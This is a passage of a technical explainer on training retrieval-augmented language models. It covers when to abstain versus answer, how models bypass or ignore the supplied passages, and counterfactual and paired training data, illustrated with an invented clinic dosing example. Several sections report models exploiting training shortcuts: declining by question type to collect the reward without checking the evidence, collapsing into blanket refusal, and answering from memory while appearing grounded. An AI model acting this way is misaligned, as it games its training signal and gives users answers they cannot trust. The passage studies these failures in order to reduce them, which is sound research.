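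The experiment's design probably explains much of why the two mixes with refusals failed to teach abstention, so the result is weak evidence that SFT can't teach it. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA questions used in the mixes had sufficient context, so a sample of 2,000 would contain roughly 1,120 without it. Changing 400 of those responses to "I don't know" leaves about 720 that still pair insufficient passages with the expert answer, almost two for every refusal. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever checkpoint gave the most correct answers, which favours a model that seldom declines, and they note that different checkpoints gave very different results.

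In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested models trained to give the correct answer whatever the passages contained, including RetRobust, which Yoran and colleagues trained partly on irrelevant passages. RetRobust was good at ignoring bad passages when it could answer correctly without them, but it never declined to answer a test question, even though the instructions allowed it to.

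### Answering from memory with a notice

Always declining when the passages fall short would lose many correct answers. The large models that Joren and colleagues tested were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers had been learned in training, and some were correct guesses on yes-or-no questions. Others combined a fact from the passages with one learned in training, such as which role an actress had played in a sitcom.

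When the passages lack the answer, how often a model can answer from its own knowledge depends on the subject. Sun and colleagues sorted test questions by whether the passages contained the answer and whether the model could answer without them. Among the questions whose passages lacked the answer, LLaMA-3-8B could answer about 37% on TriviaQA but only about 10% on Natural Questions and on WebQuestions. For questions about a clinic's own rules, the figure would be close to zero.

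This sorting determines the preferred response in their training data, which is the correct answer if either the passages or the model can supply it, and "I don't know" if neither can. When neither can, they even mark the correct answer as a response to avoid, because rewarding it could encourage speculation. The same reasoning rules out "20 mg a day" for the shortened protocol page.

Their answers from memory aren't labeled, though, so a reader can't tell them from answers based on a document. In *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model puts the supporting sentences in an evidence block if it judges the passages sufficient. Otherwise it opens a different block, warns that the passages don't support an answer, and may offer a best guess. Training rewards the model for choosing the correct block but doesn't score the guess, so that the model has no incentive to rely on memory.

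In SFT, every token of the response counts towards the loss, so a guess can't be left unscored. If the pharmacist writes the notice and then adds "probably 20 mg a day", the example still trains the model to produce a figure it doesn't know, only with a disclaimer in front. A safer way to build such examples would be to ask the model the question without passages, keep its own answer only if it is reliably correct, and put the notice before it. If the model's answer doesn't meet that standard, for example if it says 40 mg, the response should stop after the notice.

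### Over-answering and over-abstention

Training a model to decline predates most of this work on retrieval. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every training question without passages and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In another version, they replaced the answer with a refusal. The main version beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons of how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. But it still teaches facts the model didn't know, because it keeps the correct answers to questions the model got wrong.

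R-Tuning tests whether the model knows the answer, but a grounded system has to check whether the passages contain it. One variant of R-Tuning doesn't use the correct answers and counts a question as known if the model gives consistent answers when asked ten times. The clinic's model could pass that test by saying "40 mg" ten times, even if the passages didn't contain that dose.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built a benchmark called PFaithBench around the question of what the passages contain. Each question comes with two contexts that differ only in the key information. Let y⁺ be the model's response with the sufficient context and y⁻ its response with the insufficient one. A judge labels each response C (correct), W (wrong) or IDK ("I don't know"). Then

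over-answering = P(y⁻ = C or W)

over-abstention = P(y⁺ = IDK)

A correct answer counts as over-answering if the context is insufficient, because the model can't have got it from the passages. A third measure gives the share of questions on which the model makes both decisions properly:

right decisions = P(y⁺ = C or W, and y⁻ = IDK)

This measure covers only whether a model answers or declines, so a wrong answer still passes when the context is sufficient. Most of the 39 existing models that Zhang, Peng and colleagues surveyed over-answered much more than they over-abstained.

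### Prompts that differ only in the evidence

Zhang, Peng and colleagues made training data using the same method as for the benchmark. For multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, they replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one. For single-hop questions, which need only one passage, a language model removed or obscured the sentence containing the answer.

They trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The rewards were as follows.

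| Context | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

One version of the training data included a sufficient and an insufficient context for each question, with a balanced mix of multi-hop and single-hop questions. Two mismatched versions took all the sufficient contexts from one kind of question and all the insufficient ones from the other. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent.

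| Training data | Multi-hop: right decisions | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Single-hop: right decisions | Over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 56.6 | 6.5 | 49.9 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Both contexts for each question | 71.5 | 18.1 | 10.6 | 79.1 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Multi-hop sufficient, single-hop insufficient | 34.2 | 63.4 | 2.6 | 37.1 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Single-hop sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 2.7 | 3.3 | 95.6 | 16.0 | 83.2 | 1.1 |

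Training on paired contexts raised the share of right decisions on multi-hop questions from 37.7% to 71.5%. When multi-hop questions appeared only with insufficient contexts in training, the share fell to 2.7%. That model declined 95.6% of multi-hop questions even when the passages contained the answer, yet it answered 83.2% of single-hop questions when they didn't. It had evidently learned to recognise multi-hop questions and decline them, which earned the full reward for declining during training without checking the evidence. Swapping the two question sources reversed the pattern.

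The 2.7% is the lowest multi-hop result for any model trained on a mismatched mix. Qwen3-4B made the right decision on 44.1% of multi-hop questions before training, 68.8% after training with paired contexts, and 56.1% and 58.4% after training with the mismatched mixes, so even mismatched data helped it somewhat. Pairing also helped on ConFiQA, a dataset not used in training. On ConFiQA questions with true contexts, Llama-3.1-8B went from 51.0% to 80.4% right decisions.

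All of this was reinforcement learning, so applying it to SFT is an inference. The loss function gives a good reason to expect the same shortcut, however. Suppose the intact and the shortened protocol pages appear equally often in training, and a model that overlooks the dose sentence declines with probability r on both. Its average loss on the choice between declining and answering is

−½ × [ln r + ln(1 − r)]

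The loss is smallest at r = ½, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69. The model can do better only by using the dose sentence or memorising the individual prompts. In a mismatched mix, it can bring the loss close to zero by recognising the kind of question.

The paired data also mixed both kinds of question evenly across answering and declining, which alone would remove the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show that every question has to appear twice. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues used a random split instead. They ran several search systems on each question and made sure the supporting passage was present in a random half of the results. In the other half, they replaced it with a distractor to keep the number of passages the same. They warn against a cruder split in which answerable prompts contain only supporting passages and unanswerable ones only random passages, because the model could then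 easily distinguish the two.

For the clinic, the pair would be the same question and the same three pages, with and without the dose sentence. The response to the intact version is "20 mg a day" with the supporting quote, and the response to the shortened version says that the pages don't give the limit. If another page still implies the limit after the deletion, the question is still answerable, and a refusal would train the model to overlook evidence. The deletion can also leave a visible trace, such as an empty "Renal impairment" heading, that reveals the expected response.

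Automatically deleting the answer from a passage fails often enough that the results need checking. Two postgraduate students reviewed 1,000 of the machine-rewritten single-hop contexts for the benchmark and kept 762, rejecting those that still supported an answer. Nobody reviewed the training contexts. If the failure rate was similar in those, nearly a quarter of the single-hop prompts where the model was rewarded for "I don't know" may have contained the answer.

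### How many examples should decline

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also varied the share of training prompts with sufficient context from 0% to 100%. These are the multi-hop results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the part of over-answering in which the answer was correct.

| Prompts with sufficient context | Right decisions | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct despite insufficient context |
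|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.9 | 10.5 | 84.7 | 0.0 |
| 25% | 60.6 | 28.8 | 12.1 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 17.8 | 13.6 | 10.4 |
| 75% | 58.5 | 36.1 | 5.9 | 18.5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 52.8 |

Training only on answerable prompts almost completely removed the model's ability to decline questions with insufficient context. Before this training, it declined 43.4% of them. Grounded demonstrations that always include a supporting passage may carry the same risk. The same model also answered 52.8% of the questions correctly without the key evidence. The benchmark counts these answers as errors, but users of a trivia app would probably welcome them.

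An even split of answerable and unanswerable prompts did best here, but making only a quarter answerable did nearly as well. On single-hop questions, Llama-3.1-8B made the right decision 76.3% of the time with a quarter of the prompts answerable and 76.5% with half. Qwen3-4B scored the same with a quarter as with half on both kinds of question.

The best share of answerable prompts also depends on the reward. In a second set of runs, a wrong answer to a sufficient context scored −1, the same as declining. With a quarter of the prompts answerable, Llama-3.1-8B made the right decision on only 45.5% of ConFiQA's questions with true contexts, compared with 76.1% under the original reward. If the model's chance of answering correctly is p, attempting an answer beats declining by 1 + p points under the original reward but only 2p under the harsher one. The harsher reward therefore gives much less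 incentive to answer when the model is often wrong. With half the prompts answerable, the two rewards gave nearly the same result (80.7% and 81.2%). SFT uses no reward, so there is no reason to expect the same optimum there, although the collapse at both ends of the range probably carries over.

Tests of SFT itself show a less regular pattern. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a stronger model's examples of searching Wikipedia in several steps. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples ended in a refusal, the model declined 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions, so nearly all the effect on refusals came from the first 10%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53.0% with no refusals in training to between 57.0% and 59.5% with them. The training refusals came from points where the stronger model gave up, and the smaller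 model may need to give up at different points.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues compared SFT with their own reinforcement learning method on the same data, half of it with sufficient contexts and half with insufficient ones. QASPER contains questions about research papers. The figures are the percentage of correct answers when the search had found the evidence and the percentage of proper refusals or notices when it hadn't.

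| Model | Training | QASPER: answered / declined | HotpotQA: answered / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 78.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 60.8 |
| | SFT | 62.3 / 67.3 | 84.1 / 44.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 74.3 / 74.9 | 91.6 / 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 70.6 / 30.7 | 27.4 / 89.2 |
| | SFT | 62.8 / 63.0 | 87.5 / 50.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 70.1 / 74.5 | 88.9 / 44.6 |

SFT can teach a model to decline. On QASPER it raised proper refusals by 25 points for Qwen and 32 for Llama, but lowered correct answers by 17 and 8 points. On HotpotQA, it made both models decline less often when they should have. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the smaller gaps could be chance. They think SFT did worse partly because its responses contained no written reasoning, so the model learned answer templates. If so, a response that first lists the pages checked and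 what they lack might work better than a bare "I don't know".

### Rewards that score abstention

SFT cannot penalise a wrong answer, because its data contain only the desired responses. Reinforcement learning can, but many reward schemes score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a scheme, which gave −1 for anything but a correct answer, with one that gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved passages, averaged over four question sets. The paper's version of R-Tuning is SFT with "I don't know" as the response wherever the model failed all 256 attempts.

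| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| SFT on correct answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, 0 for abstaining | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Scoring abstention at 0 rather than −1 reduced wrong answers by 29 points and correct answers by about 8 points. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers again eliminated refusals and increased errors.

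The reward values determine how likely an answer must be to be right before the model gains by guessing. With a chance p of being right, an answer scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model gains by answering whenever p is above one half. A clinic would want a much higher threshold, and a score of −9 for a wrong answer would raise it to 90%. Wei and colleagues also reward a correct answer whatever its source, so their scheme permits the model to answer from memory without saying so, which the PFaithBench reward penalizes.

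A positive reward for abstaining is risky. Zhang, Fan and colleagues scored correct answers at 1, wrong ones at 0 and abstentions at a fixed value. When they trained without initial SFT, a value of just 0.05 led the model to decline 99.9% of questions. GRPO partly explains this, because it divides the difference between each response's score and the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If every other attempt scored 0, an abstention worth 0.05 is reinforced as strongly as one worth 0.9. The collapse didn't occur after initial SFT, but a fixed reward of 0.2 still lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 48.8%.

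Their remedy ties the reward to the difficulty of the question. If the model answered a training question correctly with frequency p beforehand, abstaining on it earns

1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

where γ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the model should prefer to try. A further term lowers this reward when the model declines more often than expected and raises it when it declines less often. With γ at 0.2, and before that adjustment, abstaining is worth 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it never gets right. Accuracy then fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%, while the share of given answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%.

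These methods can follow SFT rather than replace it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-3B on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning, and also trains the model to follow a refusal with a clarification. Preference training is another option for a team that already has paired prompts. Sun and colleagues use the model's own wrong answers as the rejected responses. For the shortened protocol page, the preferred response would say that the limit is missing, and the rejected one would be "40 mg a day".

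## Keeping the model from ignoring the passages

A model that correctly declines to answer when the pages lack the dose may still ignore the pages when they contain it. After fine-tuning, the invented clinic's model might answer "20 mg a day" because it reads the protocol page or because it has memorized the answer. The response and the training loss are the same in both cases, so the difference appears only when the page changes. If the clinic lowers its limit to 10 mg, a model that reads the page will answer 10 mg, while one that relies on memory will still answer 20 mg.

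*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "evidence bypass". The model answers correctly from the original document, then keeps that answer after someone edits the document to support a different one.

### One document for each question

Xu and colleagues prove that ordinary grounded data can't rule out a model that ignores the passages. Suppose each training question comes with one document, and a model uses that document to answer correctly every time. Because no question appears with two different documents, a second model can ignore the documents and still give each training question the same answer probabilities as the first. The two models then have identical loss on every example.

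This describes the data but does not predict the result of training. Copying from a page is often easier than memorising thousands of unrelated answers. But if the model already favours the document's answer, relying on memory is an easy way to lower the loss.

A toy model from the same paper makes this concrete. Suppose the model chooses between 20 mg and 10 mg, and

P(20 mg) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + cv))

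Here u is the model's lean towards 20 mg from the question alone, v is the weight it gives to the page, and c is +1 if the page gives 20 mg and −1 if it gives 10 mg. The loss on the original page depends only on u + v, so training on that page can't determine how much of the sum comes from memory and how much from reading. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | u | v | Loss on the 20 mg page | P(20 mg) on the 10 mg page | Average loss on both pages |
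|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the page | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Relies on memory | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.55 |

Adding the edited page to the training data separates the two. A model that uses only the question can't get its average loss on the pair below ln 2 (about 0.69), just as it can't with the intact and shortened protocol pages.

The paired sufficient and insufficient contexts that Zhang, Peng and colleagues used don't rule out this kind of memorising. A model could check whether the page mentions a dose limit for kidney disease, decline if it doesn't, and give the number from memory if it does. It would then answer and decline correctly without reading the dose.

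### Higher accuracy with weaker use of the document

Xu and colleagues tested this on QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 language-processing papers, and on PeerQA, which has 579 questions that reviewers asked about 208 papers. For each suitable question, they changed one fact that determines the answer, such as a name, a number or the direction of an effect. They updated any sentences that depended on it and left the rest unchanged. People reviewed the test pairs before they were given to any model.

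They trained Qwen3-4B on the unedited documents in three ways. Answer-only SFT used only the answers. Reasoning SFT imitated the written reasoning of a 30-billion-parameter teacher model, keeping only samples that ended in the correct answer. In on-policy distillation, Qwen3-4B wrote its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

The bypass rate is

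P(original answer on the edited document | correct answer on the original document)

The table gives QASPER results as percentages, averaged over three training runs. The second-to-last column is the share of questions the model correctly declined to answer after the researchers deleted the evidence. The last column is the share of claims in the model's responses that the document supports.

| Training | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Bypass | Declined, evidence deleted | Claims supported |
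|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Answer-only SFT | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning SFT | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |

The more a method improved results on the original, unedited papers, the more it worsened them on every other measure. A developer who tested only on those papers would choose distillation, which is the worst of the four methods at following the evidence.

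Bypass rates are a little awkward to compare because each model answers a different set of questions correctly on the original documents. Multiplying the first and third columns gives the share of all questions that a model answered correctly on the original and then answered the same way after the edit. This share was 9.8% for the untrained model and 18.8% for the distilled model. The distilled model still did well when the researchers only paraphrased the key passage (51.9% correct), so altered wording alone doesn't explain its behavior on edited documents. On PeerQA, distillation raised accuracy on original documents by 2.1 points and lowered it on edited ones by 2.6.

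The damage from answer-only SFT is small enough that it might be noise. Reasoning SFT is more worrying for grounded demonstrations, since RAFT-style responses also contain reasoning. In the RAFT experiments, written reasoning seemed to help the model find the right passage among distractors, but here it was associated with more bypass than bare answers were. One plausible reason is that the filter checked only the final answer, so samples that reached the right answer through steps the supplied document doesn't support could still enter the training data. Checking each claim against the document would remove such samples, but Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

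They tested whether the student model's tendency to ignore the passages depends on its initial preference for an answer. They measured how strongly the untrained student favoured the original answer with no document in the prompt, then divided the questions into quarters by that measure.

| Training | Weakest lean | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 | 21 | 29 |
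| On-policy distillation | 17 | 24 | 34 | 49 |
| Distillation on paired documents | 14 | 19 | 25 | 35 |

Distillation added 5 points of bypass where the lean was weakest and 20 where it was strongest, which fits the toy model well. This also suggests that the clinic's 20 mg limit is a fairly safe training example at first, because the model leans towards 40 mg and has to use the passage to answer correctly. Questions about standard facts are riskier because the model could answer them without the passage.

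The teacher was part of the problem. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher, but not the student, the exact text that determines the answer, the student's accuracy rose to 60.6% on original documents and 52.6% on edited ones, and bypass fell to 14.8%. Giving the teacher only the labels of the relevant paragraphs helped less (57.3%, 47.8% and 22.8%). Only the exact-text version in the study had less bypass than the untrained model. It requires someone to mark the critical text in every training document, but a team that writes its questions from chunks already knows roughly where that text is.

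### Reliance on context that rises and then falls

The same shift can happen within a single training run. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on general instruction datasets. During training, they gave the models passages that contradicted known facts and counted how often the answers followed the passage. On 400 questions about fictional world events, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 40% to almost 90% early in training, then gradually declined. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, kept rising long after the decline began.

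Goyal and colleagues tried several changes to the training data to find the cause.

| Training data | Did reliance on context still fall? |
|---|---|
| Alpaca without examples that mention countries or capitals, tested on capitals | Yes |
| Only the Alpaca examples that include a context, about 30% of the total | Yes |
| SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word | Yes |
| Alpaca without the quarter of examples that are easiest to predict with the context removed | Barely |
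| SQuAD without the corresponding quarter | No |

The SQuAD result matters most here because those examples are grounded demonstrations. Even with the answer in every passage, the model kept using the passages only when the training data excluded examples it could have answered without them.

The proposed explanation is that early in training, the examples that need the context have the highest loss, so they produce most of the gradient (the signal that determines how the weights change) and train the model to use the context. Once the model does well on those, most of the remaining gradient comes from examples where the context only repeats what the model has already learned, and the model can lower its loss on these by relying more on memory.

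Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one attention layer. Attention is the set of weights by which a network draws on earlier tokens. They follow the quantity

P(context answer) / (P(context answer) + P(remembered answer))

and show that, under their assumptions, it is higher after the first training step than either before that step or after the second. Attention to the context also rose and then fell in Llama-2-7B, although they don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

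A team can apply their filter to grounded demonstrations by computing the loss on each response with the passages removed. In the invented clinic data, "20 mg a day" has a loss of 2.30 without the protocol page and should stay. If the model gives "40 mg a day" a probability of 0.9 for healthy adults without the page, that response has a loss of 0.11 and is a candidate for removal. The usual advice is to avoid facts the model doesn't know, because they are dangerous in closed-book demonstrations, but they are useful in grounded ones because they teach the model to use the passages.

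Averaging the filter's loss over the whole response can make the page look less necessary than it is, because once the response has quoted the dose, its final answer is easy to predict without the page. It would make sense to measure the loss on the first mention of the dose separately. The filter also measures the model only as it was before training. Goyal and colleagues show in their one-layer network that training can make the model memorise an answer that it initially needed the context for. After several epochs, the 20 mg example could start to encourage the model to answer from memory.

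In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues report that models trained with context attended more to the supplied text and relied less on parametric knowledge than models trained without it. This is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because Lee and colleagues compared different kinds of training data, while Goyal and colleagues followed one model over time. Training with passages can work better than training without them and still give worse results if it goes on too long.

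### Marking the prompts that need their context

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at using a passage even when the passage doesn't contradict what the model has learned. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) hid one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most of the eight open-weight models they tested did worse after instruction tuning. Removing the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's, restored much of the lost performance. The models could still find the sentence, but they gave the user's text less attention when the template marked it as the user's.

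Raising that attention by hand improved Llama-2-13B's score on the hidden-sentence test only slightly, from 92.1% to 93.8%, and slightly lowered its score on a reading test that involves arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues therefore changed the training data. They scored each response in three instruction datasets by how much attention its tokens paid to the user's text:

score = average over response tokens of (highest total attention to the user's text by any head)

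They used the heads of one middle layer. A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in each layer. With a threshold of 0.6, only 10% to 23% of the instructions counted as depending on the context. They added a special indicator token to these prompts and fine-tuned as usual. After training, users add the same token to a prompt when they want the model to rely on the supplied text.

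Accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest effect was on the hidden-sentence test, where the success rate of Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, rose from 33.8% to 70.1%. The same model's rating for general helpfulness fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

None of these tests includes a conflict between the passage and the model's memory, so they don't show that the indicator makes the model less likely to ignore the passage. The indicator would do nothing for a dataset of only grounded demonstrations, because the token would be in every prompt and couldn't distinguish one kind from another. It makes more sense for a team that mixes grounded demonstrations with ordinary chat data.

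### Training on edited passages

A more direct remedy is to put counterfactual passages in the training data, so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer. In *DisentQA* (2022), Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues trained Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model on Natural Questions. They took 85,540 ordinary examples and made 30,653 counterfactual ones by replacing the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type. In one example, Brazil replaces Ukraine as the country that borders Belarus and Romania, so the correct response becomes "Brazil". They also trained some versions of the model on empty and random passages, with "unanswerable" as the correct response.

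| Training passages | Correct, original passage | Correct, edited passage | Declined, random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 66.8 | Not tested |
| Original and edited | 80.7 | 79.6 | Not tested |
| Original, empty and random | 80.8 | 69.3 | 27.7 |
| All four kinds | 78.3 | 85.0 | 99.3 |

Training on edited passages improved accuracy on other edited passages by about 13 points without lowering accuracy on the originals. It also raised how often the model declined to answer in the test from 27.7% to 99.3% (last column). This is more surprising, because the version without edited passages had already trained on 85,540 random passages with "unanswerable" as the response. Perhaps the model has to learn to look for the answer in the passage before it can detect that the answer is missing.

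Neeman and colleagues also trained a version of the model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. For the clinic's edited page, the answers would be "10 mg" from the page and "40 mg" from memory. When the training data didn't include all four kinds of passage, the two answers were nearly always the same, even when the passage contradicted the model's memory. After training on all four, the model gave matching answers on only 18.5% of the edited passages.

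*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) introduced a similar recipe, knowledge-aware fine-tuning. After this training, Google's PaLM 540B followed passages that conflicted with its own knowledge 24 times as often as it did after fine-tuning on noisy data. Most of the gain came from edited passages. Leaving out irrelevant passages also helped, because it removed examples whose answer was neither known to the model nor contained in the passage. RAFT creates such examples when it removes the supporting passage but keeps the expert answer. They may teach the model to ignore its passages as well as to fabricate.

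Training on edited passages has limits. Goyal and colleagues added edited passages to Alpaca, increasing its size by 10%. The model then more often followed altered biographies, which closely resemble the added data, but it did no better when an instruction asked for an unusual ending to a famous quotation. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, which they attribute to the edited examples discouraging answers that happen to be true. Neeman and colleagues saw no such drop, possibly because they mixed their edited passages with nearly three times as many originals from the same dataset.

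### Changing 20 mg to 10 mg

Xu and colleagues give rules for making edits. These rules are necessary because, as the clinic's protocol shows, changing one number isn't enough if other sentences depend on it.

| Invented text | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol, main rule | In renal impairment, do not exceed 20 mg a day. | In renal impairment, do not exceed 10 mg a day. |
| Protocol, tablets | These patients may take one 20 mg tablet daily. | These patients may take one 10 mg tablet daily. |
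| Page on healthy adults | The maximum is 40 mg a day. | The maximum is 40 mg a day. |
| Response | 20 mg a day, half the usual maximum. | 10 mg a day, a quarter of the usual maximum. |

If the tablet line still listed 20 mg, the edited page would contradict itself, and "10 mg a day" would no longer be the only answer it supports. The response needs as much care as the page, because replacing only the dose would leave "half the usual maximum" in place and train the model to make a false claim about its sources.

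The new value should be plausible, in the same unit, and different from the answer the model would give without the page. Changing the limit to 40 mg would make the edited page match that answer, so the model could answer correctly without using the page.

A realistic page probably works better than a one-line contradiction. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions in three model families. The tuned models were much more likely than the base models to reject a terse, unsupported false statement, but this difference depended on how the prompt presented the false fact. Editing a whole page coherently avoids training the model on terse contradictions that it will rarely encounter.

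The edited protocol must never reach the clinic's search index. A nurse who retrieved the 10 mg version could not tell that someone had written it to train a model, and a model that follows its passages faithfully would repeat it. Xu and colleagues require clear labels on their edited papers for the same reason.

### Training on both versions together

Xu and colleagues built their repair for distillation around such pairs. Each question appears with two documents that support different answers, and both go into the same training batch. The student learns from the teacher on each document as before. An additional loss compares the two possible answers on each document:

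pair loss = Σ max(0, m − s(right answer) + s(other answer))

Here s is the average log-probability per token of an answer, and m is how much higher s should be for the right answer than for the wrong one, which they set to 0.2. The sum runs over the two documents.

Suppose the model gives "20 mg" a score of −0.1 and "10 mg" a score of −2.0 on the clinic's original page. The right answer leads by 1.9, so this page adds nothing to the loss. On the edited page, where "10 mg" is right, it scores −1.2 and "20 mg" scores −0.5. The loss is 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.9, and training raises the score of "10 mg" relative to "20 mg" until "10 mg" leads. A model that ignores the page gives each answer the same score on both pages, so it can't bring the total loss to zero.

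The table compares this method with simpler uses of the same pairs on QASPER.

| Training | Correct, original | Correct, edited | Bypass | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, original documents | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Distillation, paired documents | 52.1 | 38.5 | 27.2 | 62.3 |
| Distillation, paired documents and pair loss | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |
| Answer-only SFT, paired documents | 50.5 | 42.0 | 25.3 | 63.8 |

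Training on pairs alone made the distilled model drop the original answer more often, but not find the new one more often. With the pair loss added, it did both. Across both datasets and two student sizes, the full method recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy that distillation had lost on edited documents and kept 80% to 85% of the gain on the originals. It lowered ordinary accuracy on QASPER by half a point and required making and checking a second version of each document. The repaired model still bypassed the evidence more often than the untrained one (25.9% against 20.1%).

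Both figures in the SFT row are slightly worse than they were without the pairs. Answer-only SFT on the original documents alone had scored 43.8% on edited documents, with 23.7% bypass. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, and differences this small may be chance. But their study doesn't support the idea that paired documents are enough to fix SFT, whatever the theory implies about the best possible loss. *DisentQA* had far more edited examples and used short passages instead of whole papers, which may be why plain SFT worked so much better there.

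### Preferring the passage over memory

Preference training can also penalise the answer the model remembers, which SFT can't do. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies preference training to cases where a passage conflicts with the model's memory, and introduces a dataset called ConFiQA for training and testing.

ConFiQA starts from 30,295 facts about popular Wikipedia subjects, which a model has probably learned well. GPT-4 wrote a description containing each fact, and the researchers then replaced the key name and its aliases with another name of the same type. The dataset has three parts with 6,000 questions each. Questions in one part are about a single altered fact. Questions in the other two require a chain of two to four facts, with one fact altered in one part and all of them altered in the other.

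One example question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The supplied passages falsely state that Moore is American and that Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The preferred response uses these passages to reach the answer Komšić. The rejected response, which Bi and colleagues call stubborn, uses the real facts to reach Charles III.

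Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), with the loss

−ln σ(β [ln (π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the model before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. For the clinic's edited page, "10 mg a day" would be preferred and "40 mg a day" rejected.

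The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the altered passages.

| Model | One fact: before / SFT / DPO | Chain, all altered: before / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5 / 63.2 / 92.3 | 38.8 / 39.3 / 52.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8 / 36.9 / 69.7 | 21.7 / 23.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 / 39.4 / 78.6 | 14.1 / 13.8 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 / 24.8 / 74.3 | 10.0 / 11.5 / 54.9 |

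DPO's gains are very large, but SFT's effect is suspiciously small. SFT on thousands of responses that follow the passage should change a model's scores by more than a point or two, as it did in *DisentQA*. Bi and colleagues conclude that SFT fails to generalise the goal of following the context, but they may have trained their SFT models too little.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, offer a second comparison, in which every method starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tested the methods on CounterFact, a set of altered facts, using only questions that the model could answer from memory. The score is the share of answers that followed the passage, counting only answers that matched either the passage or the model's memory.

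| Training | Followed the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for correct answers | 56.9 |
| SFT without conflicts | 58.3 |
| SFT on a mixture like knowledge-aware fine-tuning | 60.2 |
| SFT, 78% of examples with conflicts | 62.0 |
| DPO on ConFiQA | 64.6 |

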